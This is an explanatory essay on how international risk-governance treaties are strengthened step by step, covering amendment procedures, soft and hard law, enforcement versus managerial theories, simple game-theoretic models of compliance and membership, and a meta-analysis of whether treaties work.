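# Incremental reform and treaty hardening in international risk governance

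## What does it mean to strengthen a treaty step by step?

International risk governance consists of the treaties, organisations and working practices that states use to deal with dangers no single state can contain, such as nuclear and biological weapons, pandemics, climate change and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. Many agreements in this field start out weak. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, Rhodes and Kemp (2024) mapped the rules on hazards that could kill at least a tenth of humanity. International law covers several of these hazards, including nuclear weapons and climate change, but they judged the coverage usually inadequate because the institutions often lack clear means of enforcement.

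Treaty hardening means making an existing agreement more binding, more precise or better verified, or creating more serious consequences for breaking it. Incremental reform means change through a series of limited steps, within or alongside existing institutions. The two often go together, but states can also harden an agreement in a single step, and a long series of small reforms can fail to harden it at all.

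### How a treaty comes into force

A treaty is an agreement between states, or between states and international organisations, that creates obligations under international law. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a practical guide for governments, describes the usual process. Negotiators adopt a text, which then opens for signature. Signing normally obliges a state only to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state commits itself to the treaty by ratifying it. To do this, the government obtains whatever approval its own constitution requires and then deposits a formal instrument with the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty's records. A parliamentary vote has no international effect without that deposit. A state that did not sign in time can usually accede, which takes one step and has the same legal effect as ratification.

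Even a ratified treaty may not bind anyone yet, because most treaties set a threshold for entry into force. The 1967 refugee protocol needed six states to join, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs every state listed in its annex, so a single state on the list can keep it out of force. There can also be a wait before states can sign. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, the General Assembly adopted a convention on negotiable cargo documents in December 2025 that would open for signature only in the second half of 2026.

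### Soft law and hard law

International lawyers call some commitments soft and others hard. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, split that distinction into three dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds a state, so that a breach exposes the state to claims and remedies under international law.
- Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, authorises or forbids.
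- Delegation is the authority that states have granted to third parties, such as courts, arbitrators or international organisations, to interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and sometimes to make further rules.

Hard law scores high on obligation, precision and delegation, or at least on obligation and delegation. Soft law covers the many weaker combinations. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property scores high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise and expressly not binding. Drafters can also soften a binding text by adding an escape clause, using a verb such as "endeavour", or letting each state weigh its own priorities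 first, as the climate convention does.

Hardness differs from depth, which is how much an agreement demands of its members. Abbott and colleagues left both the stringency of a rule and the record of compliance out of their definition of hardness, because including them would make it impossible to test whether hard law works better than soft law. In their example, drivers normally travel at 50 miles an hour. A precise limit of 55 would not slow them down, but a vague instruction to drive slowly might bring them down to 40. They also do not claim that harder is always better, since states that disagree about the norm or guard their sovereignty closely may accept only a softer form.

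### Verification, enforcement and risk pricing

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep their commitments. An electricity company does this when it sends someone to read the meter instead of taking the customer's word. Treaties differ widely in how much verification they provide. According to Rhodes and Kemp, the organisation that oversees the chemical weapons ban has around 500 staff and runs inspections, while the biological weapons convention has a three-person support unit and no verification regime.

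Enforcement means imposing consequences that leave a violator worse off than if it had complied. Suppose a bus ticket costs £2 and an inspector catches one fare-dodger in twenty. A fine below £40 leaves dodging profitable on average, and if the company halves the inspections, it has to double the fine to keep the same deterrent. Verification and enforcement can therefore partly substitute for each other, but a fine is useless if nobody checks. No inspector has police powers over states. Instead, injured states retaliate within legal limits, for example by withdrawing trade concessions, and some organisations can withhold money, technical help or the right to take part.

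Risk pricing makes those who create a risk pay for it in advance, through liability, insurance, levies or more expensive financing. For example, a new driver with a fast car pays a higher insurance premium before any accident. The insurer has to estimate the risk, but doesn't have to prove that the driver broke a rule.

### Five legal routes to a stronger agreement

States can change an agreement in at least five ways, which differ mainly in how many governments must act before a new rule takes effect.

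One way to strengthen a treaty is to add a protocol, a later treaty that sets specific duties. The original treaty is then a framework convention, which sets aims and institutions and leaves the duties for later, as the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer did. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works in a similar way. It has separate protocols for categories such as blinding lasers, and a state that joins must accept at least two of them. Willing states can move ahead under a protocol without waiting for the rest, but it places no duties on states that stay out.

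Amendment by ratification changes the existing text. A party proposes a change, the treaty's secretariat circulates it, the parties adopt it, and each government then goes through ratification again. InforMEA's *Environmental Governance*, an entry in an online glossary of environmental law, gives the general rule that an amendment needs the consent of all the parties unless the treaty contains a special procedure. Many treaties require only two-thirds or three-quarters of the parties to accept. The number of acceptances needed can still change, because the UN Secretary-General, when acting as depositary, calculates the fraction from the current number of parties rather than the number when the amendment was adopted. If a treaty grows from 90 parties to 120 before the threshold is met, a two-thirds requirement rises from 60 acceptances to 80.

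Under tacit acceptance, an amendment binds the parties after a set date unless enough of them object, whereas an ordinary amendment takes effect only if enough of them accept it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, explains that it devised its version because waiting for two-thirds of governments to accept each change had led to long delays. Under the 1974 convention on safety of life at sea, most changes to the technical annexes count as accepted after two years unless they are blocked, for example by objections from more than a third of the governments, according to the copy of the agency's text in Jahajee's *How does a convention comes into force*. Such changes are routine in shipping. IMO's *Raft of shipping rules in force from 1 January 2026* includes a new duty to report containers lost at sea.

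A fourth route is through the conference of the parties, the regular meeting of a treaty's members, which can sometimes add procedures by decision, without new ratification. In 1992 the parties to the Montreal Protocol did this when they used a power in the protocol's text to adopt a detailed procedure for handling non-compliance. Fitzmaurice and Merkouris (2020) describe the work of such conferences as a source of approaches to treaty modification that classical international law did not know. The legal basis for this work is still being discussed. Fitzmaurice (2023) examined treaty-making by these conferences, and their legitimacy, in a report for the Institut de Droit International, a society of international lawyers.

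Finally, an institution's practice can change while its written rules stay the same. The competition rules in the treaty that founded the European Economic Community were mostly imprecise, and Abbott and colleagues trace how court rulings and later regulations built a rich body of law on them. They also cite the High Commissioner on National Minorities, an official of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, whose formal mandate covered only conflict prevention but who came to promote respect for legal norms too. This route needs the fewest signatures, but it depends on someone already holding a delegated power broad enough to expand, which a treaty with low delegation does not provide.

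### Who can block an amendment

The most detailed evidence on how treaties provide for their own revision comes from environmental law. In *Treaty amendment procedures*, Bélanger and Morin examined 691 multilateral environmental agreements signed between 1857 and 2015. Of these, 335 (48.5 per cent) contain amendment provisions. Those 335 agreements set out 491 separate procedures, because many have one rule for the main text and another for the annexes. Bélanger and Morin grouped the procedures into four types by who can block a change and who can decline to be bound by it.

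| Family | How it works | Share of procedures | Average amendments per treaty | Median number of parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | No change takes effect until every party has consented | About a third | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft veto | Every party can block adoption; after adoption a party can still stay out | 20% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft majority | A qualified majority adopts; a party that disagrees can stay out | 39% | 2.75 | 38 |
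| Hard majority | A majority adopts and no party can opt out; one that disagrees must normally accept the change or leave | 6% | 1.40 | 30 |

Treaties with an amendment procedure had been amended 1.42 times on average, against 0.10 times for those without one. The procedure may not explain the whole difference, since states that expect to revise a treaty have more reason to include one, and treaties with a procedure also tend to have more members. Among treaties with a procedure, amendments were concentrated in a minority. Those that had been amended at least once averaged 5.58 amendments. Dividing 1.42 by 5.58 implies that only about a quarter of the treaties with a procedure had ever used it.

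The soft majority looks like the best engine of change, but part of its lead reflects lighter work. More than half of the procedures reserved for annexes belong to this family, and annexes hold lists, quotas and technical standards, which are easier to revise than core duties. Its price is fragmentation. The Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants began with twelve substances and later gained others; at the time of the survey Australia had accepted none of 20 additions, India eight and China eleven. Bélanger and Morin suggest counting pairs of states. A treaty among six states contains fifteen pairs. If one state opts out of an amendment, five pairs remain under the old text, and if two opt out, nine do, although four of the six members accepted the change. In a large treaty the new text governs roughly the square of the accepting share, so acceptance by 80 per cent of members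 still leaves 36 per cent of the pairs under the old rule. (The count treats all states alike. For a pollutant, the absence of one large producer can matter more than dozens of pairs.)

States rarely agree to be bound by treaty changes they have not accepted. Only 16 of the 491 amendment procedures in the survey could impose a new rule on a party that neither accepts it nor leaves, and most of these concern minor matters or states with little at stake. A few could impose major changes, but they belong to treaties that states had never effectively amended. Treaties that include the United States or Russia tend to use the hard veto more. Amendment clauses were the exception in the 1950s and are now the norm in new agreements, but they have not become easier to use.

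### The two rivals of gradual reform

Given these obstacles, a government might prefer a single comprehensive bargain that covers duties, inspection, penalties and payments. This lets negotiators trade a concession on one subject for a gain on another, and it avoids years under weak rules. But every state whose participation matters must accept every hard clause at the start. The terms can also become outdated before they take effect. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea needed a further agreement on Part XI, which covers the deep seabed, in 1994, before the convention had entered into force.

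The other alternative is reform after a crisis, meaning a sudden and visible harm or near miss that puts a subject at the top of governments' agendas. Such reform may move quickly, but nobody can schedule it, and the first crisis may be the disaster that the rules should have prevented.

Laurens, a researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, defends gradual reform. She argues that international environmental law works through pragmatic compromises, which fall short of the ideal but bring incremental progress. She acknowledges that governments often see amendments as threats to their economies or sovereignty, that many developing countries lack the money to carry out new duties, and that environmental degradation is worsening despite some 3,600 agreements. She replies that treaties can still build institutions and change behaviour along the way. This is fair, but it means that counting the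 steps taken cannot show whether a danger is under control.

### When strengthening counts as stabilising

A stricter standard asks whether a strengthened agreement stabilises the danger it addresses, and it has three parts.

The rules must survive a change of government. A ratified treaty legally binds the state, whoever governs it, but most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The evidence for durability is therefore a case where a government hostile to the rules came to power and kept them.

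Compliance must also hold when a state could gain money, military advantage or relief in an emergency by breaking the rule. Compliance shows very little about a state's commitment when the state is only giving up something it never wanted.

The third condition is that protection grows at least as fast as the danger. The two are seldom measured in the same unit, so any comparison is rough. If, for example, a danger grows by 10 per cent a year and states revise the rules every five years, each revision has to increase protection by about 61 per cent to catch up. If the danger doubles every two years, each revision has to multiply protection by more than five.

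## Why might a weak agreement grow strong, and why might it stay weak?

An agreement can keep up with a growing danger only if its members keep accepting stricter rules, and scholars of international cooperation disagree about what makes them do so. Some believe that working together under mild rules leads governments to want more regulation. Others, mostly economists and political scientists who use game theory, believe that governments accept demanding duties only if they expect someone to catch and punish cheats. Treaty designers should invite every state and ask for little at first if working together changes governments' minds, but if governments need protection against cheats, it may be better to begin with a few willing states and ask for a lot.

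### Learning under mild rules

*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) calls the belief that weak agreements deepen because their members learn "transformationalist". On this view, a government joins because joining requires little of it. Its officials attend meetings, exchange data and hear other governments' reasons, and over time they come to favour somewhat stricter rules. The next round of talks starts from those new preferences.

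Downs, a critic of this view, lists four design rules that its supporters recommend: nearly universal membership, soft initial duties with few targets or deadlines, decisions by near unanimity, and negotiation instead of penalties. Soft duties attract reluctant states, the voting rule assures them that others cannot tighten the treaty without them, and the absence of penalties protects them if others do so anyway. Some supporters would replace the word "compliance" with "implementation" because they think that talk of compliance turns shared problems into disputes.

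In a more recent version of the learning view, revision is part of the institution itself. De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel (2013), in *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance*, describe a type of governance in which open participation and continual updating of rules gradually become normal practice. Members don't have to change their minds before they review the rules.

Suppose several households share a well and agree only to record how much water they draw. After a year the log shows that the water level is falling, and households that would have refused a limit at the start now propose one. The log changed their minds because they hadn't known how fast they were emptying the well. It would have much less effect on a household that sells the water and knew all along. The two camps disagree largely about which kind of household states usually resemble.

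In a related argument, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes claim in *On Compliance* (1993) that when states break rules they have accepted, the cause is very often something other than a deliberate calculation of advantage. They blame ambiguous treaty language, governments' lack of money or staff to carry out their duties, and the time that social and economic change takes. They therefore recommend better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each state is doing. They also argue that a treaty needs only a level of compliance that its members find acceptable given what it protects, rather than perfect obedience.

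The managerial school in political science is sceptical of treaties enforced by sanctions. In *The New Sovereignty*, Chayes and Chayes (1995) argue that sanctions are too costly and too difficult to organise to be reliable. Retaliation also tends to harm states that kept the rules, which lose fish too if others respond to one state's overfishing by overfishing themselves. Openness can deter breaches without sanctions, because a state expects to gain less from a breach if it thinks others will discover it quickly.

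### What a high rate of compliance can show

Supporters of the managerial view point out that states mostly keep their treaties although they rarely punish one another. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music lessons. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district without cuts. She hears equally few wrong notes in both and concludes that rehearsals make no difference, without noticing that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals now play easier pieces.

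States choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules that they expect members to break. High compliance may therefore mean that states keep their promises without enforcement, or that they promise only what they would have done anyway. Distinguishing the two requires knowing an agreement's depth, which Downs and colleagues measure as the difference between what a treaty requires and what its members would have done without it.

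By that measure, several famous agreements required little change. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number the two sides already had or were building. The second, signed in 1979, would have let their total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues also pointed out that most of the early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol.

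Chayes and Chayes were more careful about compliance than this criticism suggests. In their 1993 article, they treat the idea that states generally comply as a working assumption that nobody can verify by counting. The criticism still matters because an assumption that works well for shallow treaties may fail for deep ones.

Game theory explains why a weak agreement might stay weak. Some agreements solve a coordination problem, in which nobody gains by breaking the rule once everyone else follows it. Rules for handling emergencies at sea are an example. Other agreements resemble a prisoners' dilemma, in which all members do better if all cooperate, but each would do better still by cheating while the rest comply. An agreement of this kind holds only if members expect to lose at least as much from cheating as they gain.

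Downs and colleagues modelled a treaty between two states that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent. As the tariff cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. A cut of 5 per cent holds if a violation leads to two periods of high tariffs. Longer punishments support larger cuts, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the values chosen for the model, but deeper commitments need heavier penalties whenever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit.

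The enforcement school can also point to deliberate cheating. Under the Washington naval treaty of the early 1920s, a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded its announced size by about a fifth. Vague wording doesn't explain an excess that large. Downs adds that states often choose to leave terms vague and their own capacity weak. Negotiators may leave a term undefined because they could not agree on it, so a later meeting to "clarify" it reopens the dispute. A ministry may lack inspectors because its government preferred not to pay for them. Helping such a government can even encourage violations if others conclude that breaking the rules brings in money.

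The managerial side also has good evidence. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, although it contained no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that such deep agreements exist, but suggest that these agreements look deeper than they were because the Soviet system whose behaviour they changed soon disappeared. This argument is only partly convincing, since the two sides signed the treaty four years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

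Another possible answer is that each side expected the other to retaliate, regardless of what the treaty said. Dai, who studies how treaty members obtain information about one another, credits Downs and colleagues with showing that such expectations helped some American and Soviet agreements to hold. Dai's own research is on enforcement by domestic groups within states. These points are reasonable, but they make the enforcement theory harder to test. If any expected harm counts as enforcement, critics can hardly ever find a deep agreement without it.

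Rare punishment doesn't show whether a treaty is strong, either. A treaty may seldom punish anyone because it has deterred cheating or because its members have nothing to gain by cheating, just as a shop may have few burglaries because of a good alarm or because it has nothing worth stealing.

Governments often choose weak penalties, even if enforcement makes deeper agreements possible. Downs's explanation, which concerns the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main trade treaty before the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, is that governments may want to leave themselves a way out. Political leaders usually benefited from open trade, but they knew they might want to protect a domestic industry in a bad recession, and they could not predict when. So they agreed to penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating but low enough to accept in an emergency.

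### How the speed of detection limits depth

An agreement with tough penalties can still fail if its members discover cheating too late. Suppose a state gains b each year from an agreement. If it cheats in secret, it gains an extra g each year until the other members find out after T years. They then end cooperation for good, and the state gains nothing more. The state values a gain one year away at a fraction d, called the discount factor, of what the same gain would be worth today.

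If the state complies for ever, its gains are worth b/(1−d) in total. If it cheats, it receives the larger sum b + g each year, but only for T years, which is worth (b + g)(1−d^T)/(1−d). Compliance pays as long as it is worth at least as much as cheating. Rearranging this condition gives a limit on the temptation:

g ≤ b·d^T/(1−d^T)

If b is 10 and d is 0.9, lasting compliance is worth 100. If detection takes three years, a gain of 1 in each of those years is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, so a government that cheats gets 2.71 × (10 + g), which is more than 100 when g exceeds 26.9. The table also shows the limits for a less patient government with a discount factor of 0.8.

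| Years until detection | Largest temptation the agreement can survive, d = 0.9 | The same, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 40 |
| 3 | 26.9 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 14.4 | 4.9 |

Stricter duties are usually harder to obey, so a state gains more by breaking them. If breaking a duty gains a state an extra 25 a year, the duty can hold when other members detect breaches within three years, but not when detection takes five. Faster detection therefore allows stricter duties under the same penalty. This makes the managerial school's call for openness compatible with enforcement theory, but it also means that an agreement cannot become much stricter while its members resist inspection.

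A government's patience also matters. A government that expects to lose the next election or fears for its survival may care very little about benefits five years away. In the example, lowering the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 cuts the limit by more than half.

The formula can overstate how much temptation an agreement can survive, because it treats the cheat as losing everything once the others respond. A state that secretly builds a weapon may keep it after the treaty collapses. If detection takes three years and the cheat keeps an advantage worth 5 a year afterwards, the largest temptation the agreement can survive falls from 26.9 to about 13.5.

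Quick detection can also do harm if the evidence is uncertain. Other members may mistake innocent conduct for a breach and retaliate, which provokes further retaliation. Downs suggests that members should require more evidence when their information is poor, and pair this higher standard with a heavier penalty. But gathering the extra evidence takes time, which lengthens T, and politicians who wait for it can be accused of ignoring violations. Better instruments can shorten the delay without causing more false alarms.

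### Agreements that must enforce themselves

In the example, the injured states end cooperation as soon as they discover the breach. In practice they may be reluctant, because they would lose the benefits of cooperation too. The problem is worst with public goods such as clean air, which nobody can withhold from the state that polluted it. A state may then do best by staying outside the agreement and benefiting from other states' efforts, which economists call free riding.

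The economist Scott Barrett studied which environmental agreements can survive when no higher authority can force states to join or stay. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A simplified version of his reasoning, with invented numbers, shows how restrictive that condition is.

In a simple model, ten identical countries share the same air. Each unit of pollution a country removes is worth 1 to every country. Removing q units costs a country q²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. A country acting alone removes one unit, because a second would cost it more than the 1 it gets back. Members of an agreement also count the benefit to one another, so each removes three units in a group of three and ten units in a group of ten.

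If all ten countries cooperate, each gets a net benefit of 50, compared with 9.5 if every country acts alone. But a country that leaves the full group gets 81.5, because the other nine still remove nine units each while it removes only one. Others have the same reason to leave, so the group shrinks to three members. Each member receives 11.5 and would gain nothing by leaving. The seven outsiders receive 15.5 each, so they don't want to join. The surviving agreement adds about an eighth of the net benefit that full cooperation would have added.

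Barrett concluded more broadly that an agreement of this kind can attract many members mainly when cooperation adds little to what states would do anyway. A long list of signatories can therefore be as misleading as a high rate of compliance. This result depends on outsiders getting the same clean air as members, and it weakens if members can give one another something valuable that outsiders don't get, such as easier trade. Downs similarly argues that members can punish a polluter in another area of cooperation, since threatening to pollute more themselves is rarely credible.

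### Starting with the willing

Supporters of the learning and enforcement views agree that a state's preferences can change. Downs doubts that meetings are the main cause, and gives more weight to prices and technology. North Sea governments found it easier to ban oil-based drilling fluids once companies had developed water-based ones, and American chemical firms favoured limits on ozone-destroying gases after finding substitutes. States also get news without being members of an agreement. Negotiation can matter a good deal, but can also go on for decades without result, as the talks on Cyprus have.

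Even if states become more willing to cooperate over time, an agreement's designers still have to decide which states to admit at the start. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) addresses this question with a model of 31 states, ranked from most to least willing to cooperate. The members choose one level of cooperation for everyone, and changing it takes a two-thirds majority, or 21 votes if all 31 states are members.

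Suppose 31 states are ranked from the one that wants the strictest treaty to the one that wants the loosest, and changing the treaty takes 21 votes. Any level between the preferences of the 11th and the 21st state is then stable. If the treaty sits at the level the 15th state prefers, for example, 14 states want it stricter and 16 want it looser, so neither side has enough votes to change it.

A treaty that includes everyone from the start usually begins weak. Members can tighten it until it reaches the level preferred by the 21st most willing state, which is itself rather reluctant. At that level, only 20 states still want a stricter treaty. If all the states later become more willing, the treaty gets stricter too, but only as fast as the 21st state's preference changes.

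Sequential construction means starting an agreement with the most willing states and admitting others later. To see why the order matters, suppose for illustration that the most willing state wants to cut pollution by 60 per cent, the next by 59 per cent, and so on down to 30 per cent for the 31st. A treaty that includes all 31 states from the start needs 21 votes, so it can require a cut of only 40 per cent, the 21st state's preference. If the ten most willing states begin alone, they need seven votes and can agree on 54 per cent. When the other 21 states join immediately afterwards, they have enough votes to loosen the rule, but only to 50 per cent, because just 20 states want to go lower.

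The club can keep even more of its strictness by waiting longer to admit new members. Suppose it stays at 54 per cent and admits nobody until every state's preferred cut has risen by four percentage points. An inclusive treaty would have reached only 44 per cent by then. The 11th state now also wants 54 per cent, so only 20 states want a looser rule even after all the others join. That is short of the majority needed to loosen the treaty, the same majority that makes a weak treaty hard to tighten.

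Downs applies the same reasoning to European integration. France, Germany and their partners created the first European Communities without Britain, and he asks how long integration would have taken if they had instead offered Britain an agreement mild enough for it to accept. His comparison of environmental treaties also favoured starting with a small group and adding members later. The risk is that states that had no part in writing the rules may refuse to join. For Downs, a small, deep agreement is therefore the better choice if it gains members faster than a broad, shallow one gains depth.

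### When a larger agreement can also be deeper

The sequential model assumes that all members follow the same rule at the same level. *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) argues that this assumption produces the conflict between breadth and depth. If a treaty can set different duties for different members, a reluctant state can accept a mild duty without weakening anyone else's. Many treaties do this, including the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which set different emission limits for different states.

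In Gilligan's own model, one state proposes a treaty that assigns each invited state its own level of pollution. The treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts it, and members that cheat face punishment. In one of his numerical examples, four states would each choose a pollution level of 1 and a fifth would choose 2 if there were no treaty. The table compares a treaty among all five with one that leaves out the fifth.

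| Pollution level | All five states | Without the fifth state |
|---|---|---|
| The proposing state | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| Each of three other members | 0.11 | 0.333 |
| The fifth state | 1.34 | 2.0 |
| Total | 2.182 | 3.465 |

Admitting the fifth state lowers total pollution by more than a third. That state cuts its own pollution only from 2 to 1.34, but this benefits the other members enough that three of them accept much stricter limits in return. An agreement can therefore deepen by admitting a reluctant member, if the others are willing to make more of the cuts.

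Gilligan admits that his model leaves out the temptation to free ride, which makes Barrett's agreements so small. In the example, the fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, where it could pollute freely and still benefit from the others' cuts. It joins only because its refusal would stop the treaty for everyone, and real treaties seldom require every relevant state to accept before they take effect.

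The two models seem to suit different rules. Gilligan's argument is strong for pollution cuts, because states can divide them unequally. A complete ban leaves much less to divide, since a treaty that allowed one member to keep a few biological weapons would lose most of its purpose. Negotiators of a ban can vary the timetable, the financial help or the inspection arrangements, but they have little room to vary the duty itself.

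The sequential approach has a further weakness in security, where bans are common. It works only if the founding members gain something substantial before the others join, but the states that a security agreement most needs are often the reluctant ones it would leave out at first. Downs warns that in security and human rights, leaving out reluctant states may mean achieving almost nothing. He gives the example of developing countries agreeing among themselves not to research missile defence, which they were unlikely to do anyway.

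This warning has exceptions. More than a hundred states prepared to sign the 1997 ban on landmines, although the United States, Russia, China and India stayed outside. Many of these states had mines in their own soil, so they could gain from the ban without the major powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons also began without India and China, and Downs doubts that waiting for them would have been wiser. A partial security agreement can make sense if its members mainly threaten or harm one another, but it offers much less protection against a danger that one outsider could create for everybody.

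### Layers, lock-in and vetoes

In models of this sort, states design agreements to fit their interests. Real institutions often look different, and *A Dynamic Institutional Theory* (2003) notes a gap between the institutions that traditional game theory predicts and those that exist. Historical institutionalists, a school of political scientists, look for part of the explanation in the order of events, studying how early decisions affect which later ones are possible.

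Layering, a term closely associated with the political scientist Kathleen Thelen, means adding new rules alongside old ones without removing them. Reformers often do this because the defenders of an old rule can prevent its repeal but have less reason to oppose an addition. A protocol to a framework convention is a typical example. Over time the added rules may matter more than the original ones. Obligations may also become uneven, with the strict rules binding only the states that needed them least.

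Lock-in means that a rule becomes harder to abandon the longer it is in force. Companies buy equipment to meet it, ministries train staff to apply it, and courts base judgments on it. The rules for oil tankers show how this can begin. For more than twenty years, limits on how much oil ships could discharge at sea had little effect. From 1978 a new agreement required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, and Downs and colleagues report almost perfect compliance. In explaining this, they emphasise that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, while the managerial school emphasises that anyone can see whether a tank is there. Both features arrived together, so this case cannot show which mattered more. An owner who has paid for the tanks also has a new reason to want the rule kept, because repeal would help competitors who had spent nothing.

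A weak rule can become locked in too. The treaty's secretariat depends on continued meetings, members get used to filling in the same reports, and governments can point to the treaty when asked what they are doing about the danger. This is a serious problem for the transformational approach. Years under mild rules may make members readier to accept strict ones, or may give them a comfortable routine that they want to protect.

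Finally, reform has to pass veto points, which are stages where someone can block it, such as a national parliament that must approve a treaty or a meeting that decides by consensus. Having many veto points makes a strong agreement hard to weaken, which is how the early club in the sequential model protects its rules, but it also makes a weak agreement just as hard to strengthen.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when states cannot all agree. Under the GATT, a panel's ruling in a trade dispute took effect only if all members accepted it, so the losing state could block it and keep the rules weak. In 1995 the World Trade Organization kept the consensus requirement but reversed the default. A ruling then took effect unless all members, including the winner, rejected it, so any single state could ensure that it stood.

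## What do the statistics say about whether treaties deepen and work?

If states mostly promise what they would have done anyway, the average treaty should change very little, and treaties with penalties should do better than treaties without them. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is the broadest test of both predictions. It found that most treaties did not achieve their aims, with trade and finance as the exception, though how much confidence these results deserve depends on the study's method.

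### Pooling 82 studies

The team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records, and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects. One of the researchers told the magazine Nautilus that only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to combine. Those 82 covered 53 treaties.

The studies measured different things, such as trade flows, health and child labour. To put the results in a common unit, Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, converted each one to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of statistical uncertainty). If one treaty raised trade by 10 per cent with a standard error of 5, and another cut child labour by 4 per cent with a standard error of 2, both results have a Z-statistic of 2. They then averaged the results in six policy fields and looked for treaty features associated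 with better results.

On average, only trade and finance treaties had measurable intended effects, while treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not. The Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an apparent increase in child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them.

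There are good theoretical reasons for trade to stand out. A government can answer a broken trade promise by withdrawing its own concessions, and exporters who profit from an agreement will lobby to keep it. A later paper, *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, pools 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and also finds that the GATT and the World Trade Organization (WTO) have on average increased trade, although individual estimates vary widely. Journals sometimes distort such averages by preferring striking results, but the researchers found no sign of this here, perhaps because the first study found no significant effect and prompted debate.

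The method may still exaggerate the contrast. A Z-statistic measures how clearly a study can distinguish an effect from zero, which depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the effect. Four times as much data typically halves the standard error and doubles the Z-statistic, even if the treaty's effect is the same. Trade economists can study pairs of countries, so 150 countries give them 11,175 observations a year, while a study of prison conditions in the same countries has 150. Unless the pooling corrects for this, trade treaties will look more effective partly because researchers can measure their effects more precisely.

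Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that "no measurable effect" also covers treaties that nobody has studied well. The 53 treaties are spread over six fields, an average of about nine per field, and there are more than 250,000 treaties in the world.

### How strong is the evidence for penalties?

The researchers compared complaint, oversight, transparency and enforcement mechanisms in treaties outside trade and finance. Only enforcement mechanisms, which impose consequences such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, were associated with better results.

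The published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists enforcement among the subgroups to examine, so this comparison was planned in advance and not picked out afterwards because it looked impressive. The protocol did define enforcement more loosely, to include naming and shaming. But negotiators don't assign penalties to treaties at random. They may find it easiest to agree on penalties when every state already supports the goal, or when a powerful member is ready to impose them, and such treaties might have done well anyway. A correlation among a few dozen treaties is not enough to support Poirier and Hoffman's advice that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

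The result for transparency and oversight doesn't settle the managerial school's case either. In the enforcement models, faster detection deters cheating because a penalty follows. Estimating the average effect of each mechanism separately can miss the effect of an inspection system that works only with a penalty.

The timing of the effects also fits poorly with the enforcement theory. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman reports much smaller effects in studies of ratification than in studies of signing, and none in studies of entry into force. Penalties normally apply only once a treaty is in force, so if they were the main cause, the effects should appear after that point. The researchers conclude that negotiating and signing a treaty influences governments more than the legal duties that follow, which is close to the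 learning view. Another explanation, less favorable to treaties, is that governments sign when they have already started to change.

Small negotiating forums did better than large ones, and economic organisations did better than UN agencies. But economic organisations mostly negotiate economic treaties, so it is hard to separate the effect of the forum from the effect of the subject with only 53 treaties.

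### States join what they already meant to do

Selection bias arises when the states that join a treaty differ from those that stay out in ways that also affect the outcome. Suppose 40 of 100 governments already plan to close coal plants, and these 40 join a treaty on coal. Ten years later, their emissions have fallen by 20 per cent and everyone else's by 2 per cent. Comparing the two groups would make it seem that the treaty cut members' emissions by 18 percentage points. If the members would have cut 20 per cent anyway, the treaty had no effect, but if they would have cut only 15 per cent, it accounts for five points and the other 13 reflect who joined.

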